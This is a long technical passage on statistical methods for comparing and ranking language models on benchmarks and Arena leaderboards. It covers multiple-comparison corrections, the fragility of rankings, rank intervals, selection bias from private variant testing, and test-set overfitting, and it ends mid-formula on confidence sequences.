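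The rule that odds multiply does fail, however, for related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. To measure this, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the difference in strength by a factor k for each kind of relationship:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (uᵢ − uⱼ)

With k set to 1 for unrelated models, its estimated value was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Votes from 2025 gave less precise estimates of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, respectively. The estimate for versions depends on how ties are counted, and drops to 1.19 when a tie counts as half a win.

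A likely reason is that two similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. Unrelated answers differ in many ways, so personal taste plays a larger part. Consistent with this, pairs of models with more similar wording had more decisive votes. These are correlations, though, and the estimate for versions is based on only 17 pairs.

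The correction hardly changes the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 rating points, because 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one, because uncorrected ratings put that win rate too close to 50%. In simulations, win rates estimated from votes against other models were off by about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many votes were used. About 400 direct votes between the two versions would give a similar error, and more would reduce it.

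### Rankings without Bradley–Terry

The 129 models in those votes form 8,256 pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model describes all their win rates with 128 numbers. Evaluators who doubt this simplification can use a score that doesn't rely on it, such as a model's average chance of beating the others. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) generalizes such scores. It estimates the preference probabilities with machine learning and gives intervals that hold for all the scores at once, without the Bradley–Terry assumption that odds multiply.

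A model's average win rate depends on which opponents are included. Suppose B beats A 55% of the time, but A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C only 58%. A's average is then 57.5% and B's is 56.5%, so A ranks first despite losing to B. Adding a copy of C widens A's lead from 1 percentage point to nearly 5. A developer could exploit this by entering many slightly weaker copies of its own model. Perlitz and colleagues demonstrated this problem for rankings by average win rate.

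### Two votes out of 57,477

Even when ratings are fitted well, the top rank can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes they could remove to change the leader. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they approximated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest effect, and refitted the ratings to check whether the order had changed. The refit confirms each reversal they report, but the search can miss smaller sets that would also change the order, so passing the test does not prove that a ranking is robust.

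| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. It had lost both votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence on a model's estimated strength. If a model lost a vote it had a predicted chance p of winning, removing that vote raises its estimated strength by roughly p divided by the sum of q(1 − q) over all its votes, where q is its predicted chance of winning each one. An expected loss has a small p, so removing it changes the estimate little.

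That formula also explains how the ranking can be this fragile even when the intervals are narrow. Suppose GPT-4-1106-preview had 5,000 votes with an average p(1 − p) of 0.2, and a 90% chance of winning each of the two it lost. Removing those two votes would raise its rating by about 0.3 points. Its 95% interval would be about ±11 points, which is narrow on a leaderboard that spans hundreds of points. But if a 0.3-point change were enough to reverse the order, the gap between the two models was far smaller than either interval. An ordinary test of the gap would have found no significant difference, even with those two votes included.

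Removing the worst possible votes can also reverse a lead that is statistically significant. In direct votes between two models, a lead of 1.96 standard errors is an excess of about 1.96 × √n wins, and removing that many wins erases it:

| Direct votes | Wins to remove | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 | 6.2% |
| 57,477 | 470 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 | 0.2% |

The p-value is 0.05 in every row. The share falls because random sampling errors mostly cancel out, while the removed votes all shift the result in the same direction. A small share alone is therefore not evidence that a lead is due to chance, and shares from datasets of different sizes are hard to compare.

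This affects how to interpret the MT-bench result, in which GPT-4 led Claude-v1 on 80 questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. These may have helped, but even if both leads were equally significant, changing the leader would require dropping a share of the data about four times as large in the smaller dataset. Most of the remaining difference in robustness could be due to a larger gap between GPT-4 and Claude-v1 than between two successive versions of GPT-4.

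The finding also does not show that the two votes were wrong. An AI judge rated them atypical, but a fair sample of opinions includes atypical ones, and discarding only those that hurt one model would bias its rating. The test concerns neighbouring models in the ranking, and removing a few votes could not lift the 43rd model to first place.

An attacker, however, deliberately chooses votes that all shift the ranking in the same direction. Min and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred fraudulent votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

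## Comparing many models at once

A leaderboard that ranks 20 models compares 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, an evaluator who tested every pair at the 0.05 threshold would expect 9.5 false positives on average. The chance of at least one false positive would be about 92%, assuming that the scores of every pair of models are equally correlated.

If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.99%. The actual chance is lower because the tests share models. A model that scores low by chance can lose to many others at once, so false positives tend to occur together. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

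That probability is the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive in a set, or family, of tests. The false discovery rate is a more lenient measure, the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. An evaluator who declares 40 differences, two of them false, has made a family-wise error, but only 5% of the list is wrong. The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions, so a particular list of 40 might contain no false positives or six. *Tacet* (2026), which describes a programming language for tracking statistical validity, points out that the two rates coincide when all the models are equal. Every declared difference is then false, so the false share is 100% whenever any difference is declared.

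### Three procedures

All three procedures start from the p-values of m tests and an error allowance, here 0.05. In Bonferroni's one-step procedure, a difference is significant if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' chances, so it is at most 5%, however the tests are related.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, gives the same guarantee:

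1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and declare all the earlier ones significant.

Holm's procedure can relax its thresholds and still keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, all m₀ stay on the list until the first false positive, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/m₀, which is Bonferroni's threshold for m₀ tests. Holm's procedure detects every difference that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

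The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its threshold, and declare it and all smaller ones significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence between tests, but it is stricter because it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests.

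Software often reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For Benjamini–Hochberg, *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the formula

adjusted p₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × m/j among all j ≥ i

Holm's procedure multiplies each p-value by the number of tests still on the list. If the result is smaller than the previous adjusted value, the procedure uses that previous value instead.

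### Twelve neighbours on Legal Research Bench

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, tested 13 models on 413 legal research questions written by practising US attorneys. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations check out. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 42.9% and GPT-5.4-mini last with 12.6%. The paper gives McNemar's test for each of the twelve adjacent-rank pairs. These are the four smallest p-values:

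| Pair | Only first right / only second right | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.2 | 57 / 27 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 | 43 / 21 | 0.006 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| Grok 4.3, GPT-5.4-mini | 31 / 20 | 0.123 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 52 / 39 | 0.173 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |

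Two pairs are significant without correction, and the other eight have p-values from 0.286 to 0.901. After Bonferroni or Holm correction, only Sonnet's lead over GLM-5.2 remains significant. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, Gemini's lead over Kimi is also significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.036.

That second verdict depends on which version of McNemar's test is used. For Gemini and Kimi, the exact version gives 0.0081, just under the threshold of 0.0083, and the continuity-corrected version gives 0.0087, just over it. Benjamini–Yekutieli would not count the difference as significant with either version. Neighbouring pairs share a model, whose results count towards opposite sides in the two tests, so the tests may not meet the condition for the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee. In practice, Benjamini–Hochberg seems to work despite this kind of dependence. In Arawjo's simulations of all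 pairwise tests among equal models, it produced a false positive in only 2.5% to 3.5% of cases.

Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard supports tiers rather than a strict order. This is right for neighbouring models, but models in the same tier can still differ. No two neighbours in the range from GLM-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro differ significantly, yet the models at either end are 10.4 points apart. That gap is roughly four standard errors if the two models disagree about as often as neighbours do.

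### Which comparisons form the family

The result depends on m, the number of tests in the family, so the evaluator has to decide which tests belong together. Kotawala reports results for two families, the K − 1 pairs of neighbours among K models and all K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and chooses both before looking at any p-values. An evaluator could also compare every other model with one reference model, which again takes K − 1 tests.

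Comparisons between neighbours in a ranking are an unusual family of tests, because the scores determine which pairs are tested. Sorting also puts similar scores next to each other. Among 13 equally good models, the average gap between neighbours is only about a tenth of the gap needed for significance, so false positives are rare even without correction. But these tests miss most of the real differences, such as the one between GLM-5.2 and Gemini.

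Chandrahas argues for correcting over all pairs, since a ranking implies an order for every pair. On Legal Research Bench that means 78 tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0006, at which even Sonnet's lead over GLM-5.2 would not be significant. The lead would probably remain significant under Holm's procedure, which raises the threshold as pairs pass. About 40 of the 78 pairs are roughly 10 points or more apart, and once those have passed, the threshold has risen to 0.0013.

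The choice of which pairs to include in the family matters much less under Holm's procedure than under Bonferroni when most differences are large. In Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models on MMLU, the three closest pairs all have a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.065 over all 36 pairs. They would have the same value over the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking, because they have the three largest p-values in both families. Under Bonferroni, the smallest of their adjusted p-values would be 0.17 over the eight pairs and 0.78 over all 36.

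The reference family suits a developer who wants to know whether a new model beats existing ones. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* describes this as the usual purpose of a study that proposes a new method. But the developer has to name the reference model in advance. If the reference is whichever model ranked first, any of the 13 could have been the reference, so the safe choice is again the family of all pairs.

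### Using the correlation between tests

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst case, in which false positives from different tests never coincide. Because false positives do coincide in real comparisons, the true family-wise error rate is below 5%, and the procedures have less power than they could have at 5%.

The max-T method estimates the correlation between the comparisons from the data. The evaluator subtracts each model's average score from its scores, so that all the models have the same average, and then resamples the questions, keeping all the models' scores on each question together. Each resample yields a test statistic for every pair of models, and the evaluator records the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the significance threshold for every pair. The Romano–Wolf procedure then sets aside the pairs that exceed the threshold and recalculates it for the rest.

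For 20 equally correlated models with many questions, Tukey's test gives an exact threshold of 3.54 standard errors for a difference. Bonferroni's threshold is 3.65, so Tukey's test requires only about 5% fewer questions. The reduction is larger when some models are near-copies, because comparing two near-copies with the same third model is almost the same test twice.

Arawjo's simulations also found modest gains. On scores with partial credit, the chance of separating the best model from all the others rose from 39.3% with Bonferroni to 41.5% with Romano–Wolf. Shaffer's procedure reached 41.6% without using the correlation. It relies on the fact that if models A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so one real difference among three models implies at least two. After the first significant result, at most one null hypothesis can still be true, so the threshold rises to 0.05, where Holm's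 would be 0.025. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more questions and Shaffer's procedure for fewer, because resampling is unstable on small samples.

Small gains in power can still decide a borderline case. In Mandujano Reyes's mixed model of the MMLU-Pro results, Mistral-7B-v0.1's lead over Yi-6B (p = 0.0034) just missed Bonferroni's threshold but is significant under Tukey's test (adjusted p = 0.040). It would also have been significant under Holm's procedure, which sets a threshold of 0.0038 for the third-smallest p-value.

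He recommends starting with an omnibus test of whether the models differ at all, which here gave p = 0.0005. A significant result does not show which models differ, and one very weak model is enough to produce it, so the pairwise tests that follow still need correcting for multiple comparisons.

### From pairs to ranks

Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know a model's rank, and corrected pairwise tests can provide an interval for it. Neuhof and Benjamini use the following algorithm for one dataset with K models, where rank 1 is best:

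1. For each model, run a one-sided paired test of whether each rival is better, and correct these K − 1 tests with Holm's procedure at 2.5%.
2. The model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of rivals that are significantly better.
3. Test in the same way whether each rival is worse. The worst possible rank is K minus the number that are significantly worse.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third on Legal Research Bench. Neither of the two models above it is significantly better and, judging by the published scores, all ten below it are significantly worse, so the interval for its rank runs from 1 to 3.

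Each interval has a 95% chance of containing that model's true rank, but the chance that all 13 are right is lower. A buyer who reads the whole table before picking a model needs joint intervals, which come from applying Holm's procedure to all K(K − 1) one-sided tests at once. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) explains that the models whose joint intervals include rank 1 form a set that contains the best model with at least 95% confidence.

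The unit of analysis can matter more than the correction for multiple comparisons. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate units, every model's rank interval shrank to a single rank. That result applies only to those questions and prompts, and it doesn't account for the relationship between answers to the same question. When they used the 57 subjects as units, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. The intervals also overlapped with individual answers as units when they required a lead of more than 2 points.

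These guarantees assume that the evaluator computes the intervals once. Checking a leaderboard as results come in creates many chances for an interval to be wrong. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs sets of ranks that stay valid however often anyone checks them.

### Predicting the rank on a new dataset

A model's average rank says little about how it will do on the next dataset if its rank varies a lot. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore combine the intervals from N datasets into a prediction for a new one, with a chosen error allowance a:

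1. Calculate the model's rank interval on each dataset.
2. Sort the N best possible ranks and take the one in position (N + 1) × a/2, rounded down.
3. Sort the N worst possible ranks and take the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − a/2), rounded up.

If the new dataset comes from the same source as the old ones, its interval is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list. The prediction therefore contains the true rank with probability at least 1 − a minus the error rate of the single-dataset intervals.

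One analysis of MMLU used 47 subjects to predict each model's rank on the other ten, with *a* set to 0.5. Each model's interval runs from the 12th smallest of its best ranks across the 47 subjects to the 36th smallest of its worst ranks, and its guaranteed coverage is only 45%. Average coverage on the ten subjects was at least that high for every model. A 90% guarantee from 47 subjects would stretch each interval to the most extreme ranks found in any subject. The guarantee is conservative, though, since actual coverage ranged from 69% to 99% in simulations with the same *a*.

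They also applied the method to TabArena, which compares 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets of tabular data. TabArena's Elo ratings place one version of the nearest-neighbours method above five other methods, but the rank intervals put all its versions consistently at the bottom. Two leading methods, RealMLP and CatBoost, had identical predicted ranges, although CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets while RealMLP's was precise on some and vague on others. The scores for each dataset come from 9 or 30 overlapping splits of the same data, but the paired tests treat them as independent, so the single-dataset intervals are probably too narrow.

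### Tests over several datasets

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) set out the methods that machine learning researchers still use to compare models across datasets. Demšar reviewed five years of papers from a leading conference and found that many based their conclusions on tests such as McNemar's between every pair of classifiers, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

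For two models, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The evaluator ranks the datasets from smallest to largest absolute difference between the models' scores, then adds up the ranks of the datasets that each model won. A huge win on one dataset counts only as the largest rank. The sample size is the number of datasets, so the number of questions in each hardly matters. As in the permutation test, winning on five datasets out of five is not enough for significance.

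For more than two models he recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the models on each dataset, averages the ranks, and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance. If they do, the Nemenyi test declares two models different when their average ranks are further apart than

critical difference = q × √( K(K + 1) / 6N )

where K is the number of models, N the number of datasets, and q a constant that grows with K (2.85 for six models). With six models and 20 datasets, the critical difference is 1.69 ranks.

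According to Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), most textbooks on nonparametric statistics recommend a test based on average ranks. This test has a serious flaw, because its result for two models depends on which other models are included. Suppose A and B each beat the other on 10 of 20 datasets. If four other models all rank between them when A wins, and none do when B wins, A's average rank is better by 2.0, which is significant. Without those four models, A and B tie. Wilcoxon tests between pairs of models, corrected for multiple comparisons, avoid this problem.

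The Nemenyi test is also a poor choice for right-or-wrong scores on single questions, where most ranks are ties. In Arawjo's simulations, it separated the best model from the rest 7.8% of the time, compared with 21.0% for Bonferroni.

All these tests treat the datasets as independent draws from some wider collection, but a suite with four mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark is closer to two independent datasets than to five.

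### The case against routine correction

There are good reasons not to correct every set of comparisons. Two different models are almost never exactly equal, so the false differences that correction guards against are rare. If model A alone is right on 45 questions and model B alone on 25, also testing C and D doesn't weaken that evidence. Correction also reduces statistical power. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction over 40 pairs multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.11.

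The first objection is weaker than it looks because a significant result can be seriously wrong even when the models do differ. If the true gap is a tenth of a point, a statistically significant lead of 3 points is far too large, and it is almost as likely to favour the worse model as the better one.

The second is correct for a comparison that the evaluator named in advance, which needs no correction. But people who read a leaderboard notice the largest gaps, and the largest of 190 gaps would look impressive even among equal models. Correction allows for that picking, as long as the family includes every comparison the reader could have picked. (It can't allow for variants that a developer tested and never published.)

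Correcting for more pairs requires more questions, but the number grows slowly. By the same calculation, Bonferroni requires 1.75 times as many questions for 12 pairs and 2.6 times as many for 190. Whether to correct depends on whether a false positive would do more harm than a missed difference. A buyer choosing between two cheap models loses little by picking the slightly weaker one and can reasonably use uncorrected intervals, but a developer who announces a new state of the art should correct for multiple comparisons.

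Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix a wrong standard error. *Tacet* makes this point about leaderboards with clustered questions, where the choice of unit of analysis affects the validity of the results more than the choice of correction procedure. The MMLU analysis that gave each of the 15 models its own rank already used Holm's procedure.

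## Choosing the best of many attempts

Corrections for multiple comparisons cover only the comparisons an evaluator can list. If a developer tests 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best score, readers cannot see the other 26 attempts. The published score tends to be too high even if the questions, the grading and the standard error are sound.

### The size of the overstatement

Suppose 27 variants of a model all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tests each one on its own sample of 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.45 points, so the scores scatter around 70% and the highest is almost certainly a lucky one. For normally distributed errors, the average overstatement depends only on the number of variants:

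| Equally good variants | Average overstatement of the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The best of the 27 will therefore score about 72.9% on average. Most of this inflation comes from the first variants tried, since going from 27 to 100 raises the expected best score by only half a standard error.

Variants usually answer the same questions, which makes their errors correlated. With a correlation of ρ between scores, a share ρ of the error variance is common to all the variants. A lucky set of questions raises all their scores together, so picking the highest exploits only the remaining share:

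overstatement = √(1 − ρ) × value from the table × standard error

Yang and Chen found a correlation of about 0.71 in a typical family of related models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. At that correlation, the best of 27 scores is about 1.1 standard errors too high, or 1.6 points.

Real variants also differ in quality, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the same as the independent errors, the highest-scoring of 27 variants will score about 4.1 points above the family's average, and half of that lead will be luck. Testing many variants and keeping the best is a sensible way to build a model, but the score used to pick the winner tends to overstate its true accuracy.

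### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined this practice on Arena, drawing on about 2 million votes and on leaderboard records for 243 models from 42 developers. Those records leave out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. After the 27 tests, one model went public in second place. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.)

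In the paper's simulation of a family of variants, testing 20 of them raised the highest rating by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 variants, which can't describe the same family and is probably left over from an earlier version. In a live test, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

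The site's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates it at around 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It objects that the original simulation drew from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on that simulation, reports that the effect for identical submissions is an order of magnitude smaller than claimed.

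The two sides were largely measuring different things. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. The ratings of 20 variants must have a standard deviation of about 27 points to raise the maximum by 50, far more than voting noise would produce. Most of the 50 points must therefore come from real differences between the variants, and that part of the increase is not inflation.

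LMArena's answer to the live test is weaker. LMArena points out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but publishing only the highest-scoring copy inflates the rating even when the copies differ only by noise. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 rating points for each copy. A developer who published the better of two copies would gain 6 points on average, and one who published the best of 27 would gain about 22. The formula for independent errors applies here because each variant collects its own votes. Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between the ratings of models from the same company on Arena.

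Selection can also favour a version that the public never gets. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators then also added the openly released version.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* asked Arena to limit private variants and publish all their scores. It also complained that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing. Arena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of models first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until they have enough votes cast after release. Arena's April 2026 policy and a later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants and receive the results privately.

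If the votes from private testing stay in the calculation, new votes only gradually reduce the overstatement. With 2,000 votes for each of 27 equally good variants, the winner's rating is about 16 points too high, and another 2,000 votes for the winner would halve that to about 8. Calculating the rating only from votes cast after the release would remove the overstatement immediately.

### How many hidden attempts a lead can bear

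On most leaderboards nobody outside the company knows how many variants it tried, so there is no fixed number to correct for. Yang and Chen therefore turn the problem around and calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive. Their method compares one developer's model with one fixed rival:

1. The null hypothesis is that none of the developer's k variants truly beats the rival.
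2. Among all the cases that fit this hypothesis, the one most likely to produce a large lead is that every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The calculation assumes this case.
3. The variants' leads are correlated, because the variants resemble each other and because every lead subtracts the same rival's score. With ρ_w for the correlation between variants' scores and ρ_b for their correlation with the rival's, the correlation between leads is r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b)).
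4. The p-value is the chance that the best of k such leads reaches the observed one, z standard errors:

p = average over H of [ 1 − Φ( (z − √r × H) / √(1 − r) )ᵏ ]

5. The evaluator finds the largest k for which p is at most 0.05, and repeats this for a range of assumed values of ρ_w. The results form a curve.

In the formula, H is a standard normal variable for the luck common to all the leads, and Φ gives the share of the standard normal distribution below a given value. For a given H, the k leads vary independently, so the k-th power is the chance that all of them fall short.

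For 27 variants and a correlation of 0.5 with the rival, the lead needed for significance is as follows (the test is one-sided, so a single attempt needs only 1.64 standard errors):

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed | Equivalent number of independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 standard errors | 5 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18 or 19 |
| Unknown (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

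If every variant gave the same answers to a fixed set of questions, the number of attempts would not matter. A significant result shows that at least one variant beats the rival, though not necessarily the published one. But when the standard error is known, the same threshold still leaves at most a 5% chance of endorsing a published model that is no better than the rival.

The assumed correlation has to be the lowest between any two variants, because an average can hide one unusual variant among many near-copies, and that variant adds another chance of a lucky score. It also has to be the correlation of the score used for ranking. In Yang and Chen's five fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.89 across all questions pooled but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, because the small benchmark dominates that average. Treating MMLU's subjects as the sampled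 units raised the 0.46 to 0.92. The correlation also depends on the training method. Variants made by preference optimization, which changed the underlying model very little, had a median correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for fine-tuned variants of the same model.

### The top of the Open LLM Leaderboard

The first-ranked model on the leaderboard's original version led its nearest rival from another developer by about 1 point, or 2.61 standard errors. For a single attempt, the one-sided p-value is 0.0045. The lead can bear the following numbers of hidden variants:

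| Lowest correlation between variants | Basic calculation | Allowing for estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The right-hand column allows for errors in the estimates of the standard error and the correlation with the rival. Selection can distort both estimates, since a variant may win partly because its standard error is underestimated. Bonferroni's correction gives 11 without this allowance.

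If the developer tried five variants, the lead is still significant at a correlation of 0.56. If it tried 27, the lead is significant only when every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 with the allowance for estimation error. Yang and Chen picked out twelve families from the leaderboard, and the family with the highest minimum had a lowest pairwise correlation of 0.79. By contrast, a lead of 3.01 standard errors on the leaderboard's second version is still significant after 27 attempts, while a lead of 1.81 on the first version is no longer significant once there are three. Few of the 394 leads that Yang and Chen examined are large enough for hidden attempts to matter.

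None of this shows how many variants the first-ranked developer tried. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena, a different site. In the Open LLM Leaderboard's public records, organizations averaged 6 submissions each and 3.2% submitted at least 27 models, but these are public models rather than private variants. The correlations measured in public families may not apply to a company's unpublished models either. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance, which outsiders can't check. If the developer used benchmark scores to design new variants, the guarantee no longer holds.

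A lead that fails the test may therefore still be real, and a failure is not evidence of hidden testing. Only the developer or the site can settle these questions. The site could require developers to declare every candidate, then apply the max-T method to all the results. It could also retest the winner on fresh questions. Publishing votes is not enough. LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, but the policy allowed it to label models that never appeared in that ranking as "anonymous".

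### Tuning against a test set

A developer who looks at each score before making the next variant can inflate the result far more than one who picks the best of a fixed group of variants. Suppose someone submits 400 sets of random guesses to a benchmark of 1,000 true-or-false questions. The best set will score about 55%. If the person instead reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote over all 400, the combined answers will score about 69% without any knowledge of the subject, because the sets being combined now match the answer key slightly better than chance on average.

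The Ladder algorithm, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published in 2015, limits what a leaderboard reveals. The site publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the site repeats the previous best. If that best is 50% and the step is 5 points, fewer than one in a thousand randomly guessed submissions would change the published score, so the 400 submissions would reveal almost nothing. But this also hides real improvements of less than 5 points, and leading AI models often differ by less than that. Blum and Hardt also proposed a version that uses the standard error of the paired difference as the step. Yang and Chen describe the Ladder as a complement to their own method because it prevents the problem. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues as evidence that repeated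 testing has a limited effect in practice.

Developers now often automate this kind of tuning with software that writes many prompts for one model and keeps those that score well. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a correction called SIREN for the score reported at the end. It starts from a fixed shortlist of prompts and a set of questions that the tuning did not use. SIREN splits these questions in half at random, uses one half to give each prompt a weight, and calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. It averages the results over ten random splits. Its confidence interval accounts for the use of questions both to set the weights and to measure the score.

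The experiments covered eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, with two tuning methods (random search and the prompt-writing tool DSPy). SIREN's average error against a reference score was at most 0.2 points, while reporting the best prompt's score gave results 1 to 3 points above the reference. Not all of that excess is luck. SIREN weights prompts so evenly that one scoring 35% gets only 5% more weight than one scoring 30%, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. A developer who uses the best prompt can reasonably expect to beat that average.

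The experiment included a fairer yardstick, which picks the best prompt on one half of the questions and scores it on the other, again averaged over ten splits. The table shows how far each method came out above the reference, in points:

| Questions and tuning method | Best score on all questions | Chosen on one half, scored on the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
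| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Luck therefore contributed somewhat less than a point. (It may be less than the difference shown, because half the questions are a poorer guide to the best prompt than all of them.)

The choice of reference score can reverse the conclusion about whether tuning helped. The model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% in mathematics with its default prompt. At one tuning budget, the best DSPy prompt scored 21.4%, which Zhang and colleagues count as a false improvement because the reference score was 19.3%. But prompts chosen on one half of the questions averaged 21.1% on the other half, so tuning probably did help. SIREN's reference score suits someone who would pick almost at random from the shortlist. The split-half score is more relevant to a developer who will deploy the winner, although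 its confidence intervals are less reliable when several prompts are nearly tied. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, choosing a single winner reduced the coverage of 95% intervals to 89.8%, whereas smooth weights kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An evaluator who checks one comparison repeatedly as the data come in is also making many attempts. If the two models are equally good and the evaluator tests at the 0.05 threshold after each fifth of the data, stopping at the first significant result, the false-positive rate is 14% instead of 5%. It is 19% with ten checks, and it approaches 100% if data collection and checking continue indefinitely.

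Arena's rules prevent this only for public models. Once testing of a public model begins, Arena does not pause or end it early, but a developer may withdraw an unreleased model at any time.

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every new observation, built so that all the intervals together have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The evaluator can then stop at any moment, for any reason. One way to build such a sequence is to treat the test as a series of bets. Recall that if models A and B are equally good, each discordant question is like a coin toss. Start with a stake of 1 and bet on each discordant question in turn. After A has won b of them and B has won c, multiply the stake by

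2(b + 1)/(b + c + 2) if A wins the next one, or 2(c + 1)/(b + c + 2) if B does.

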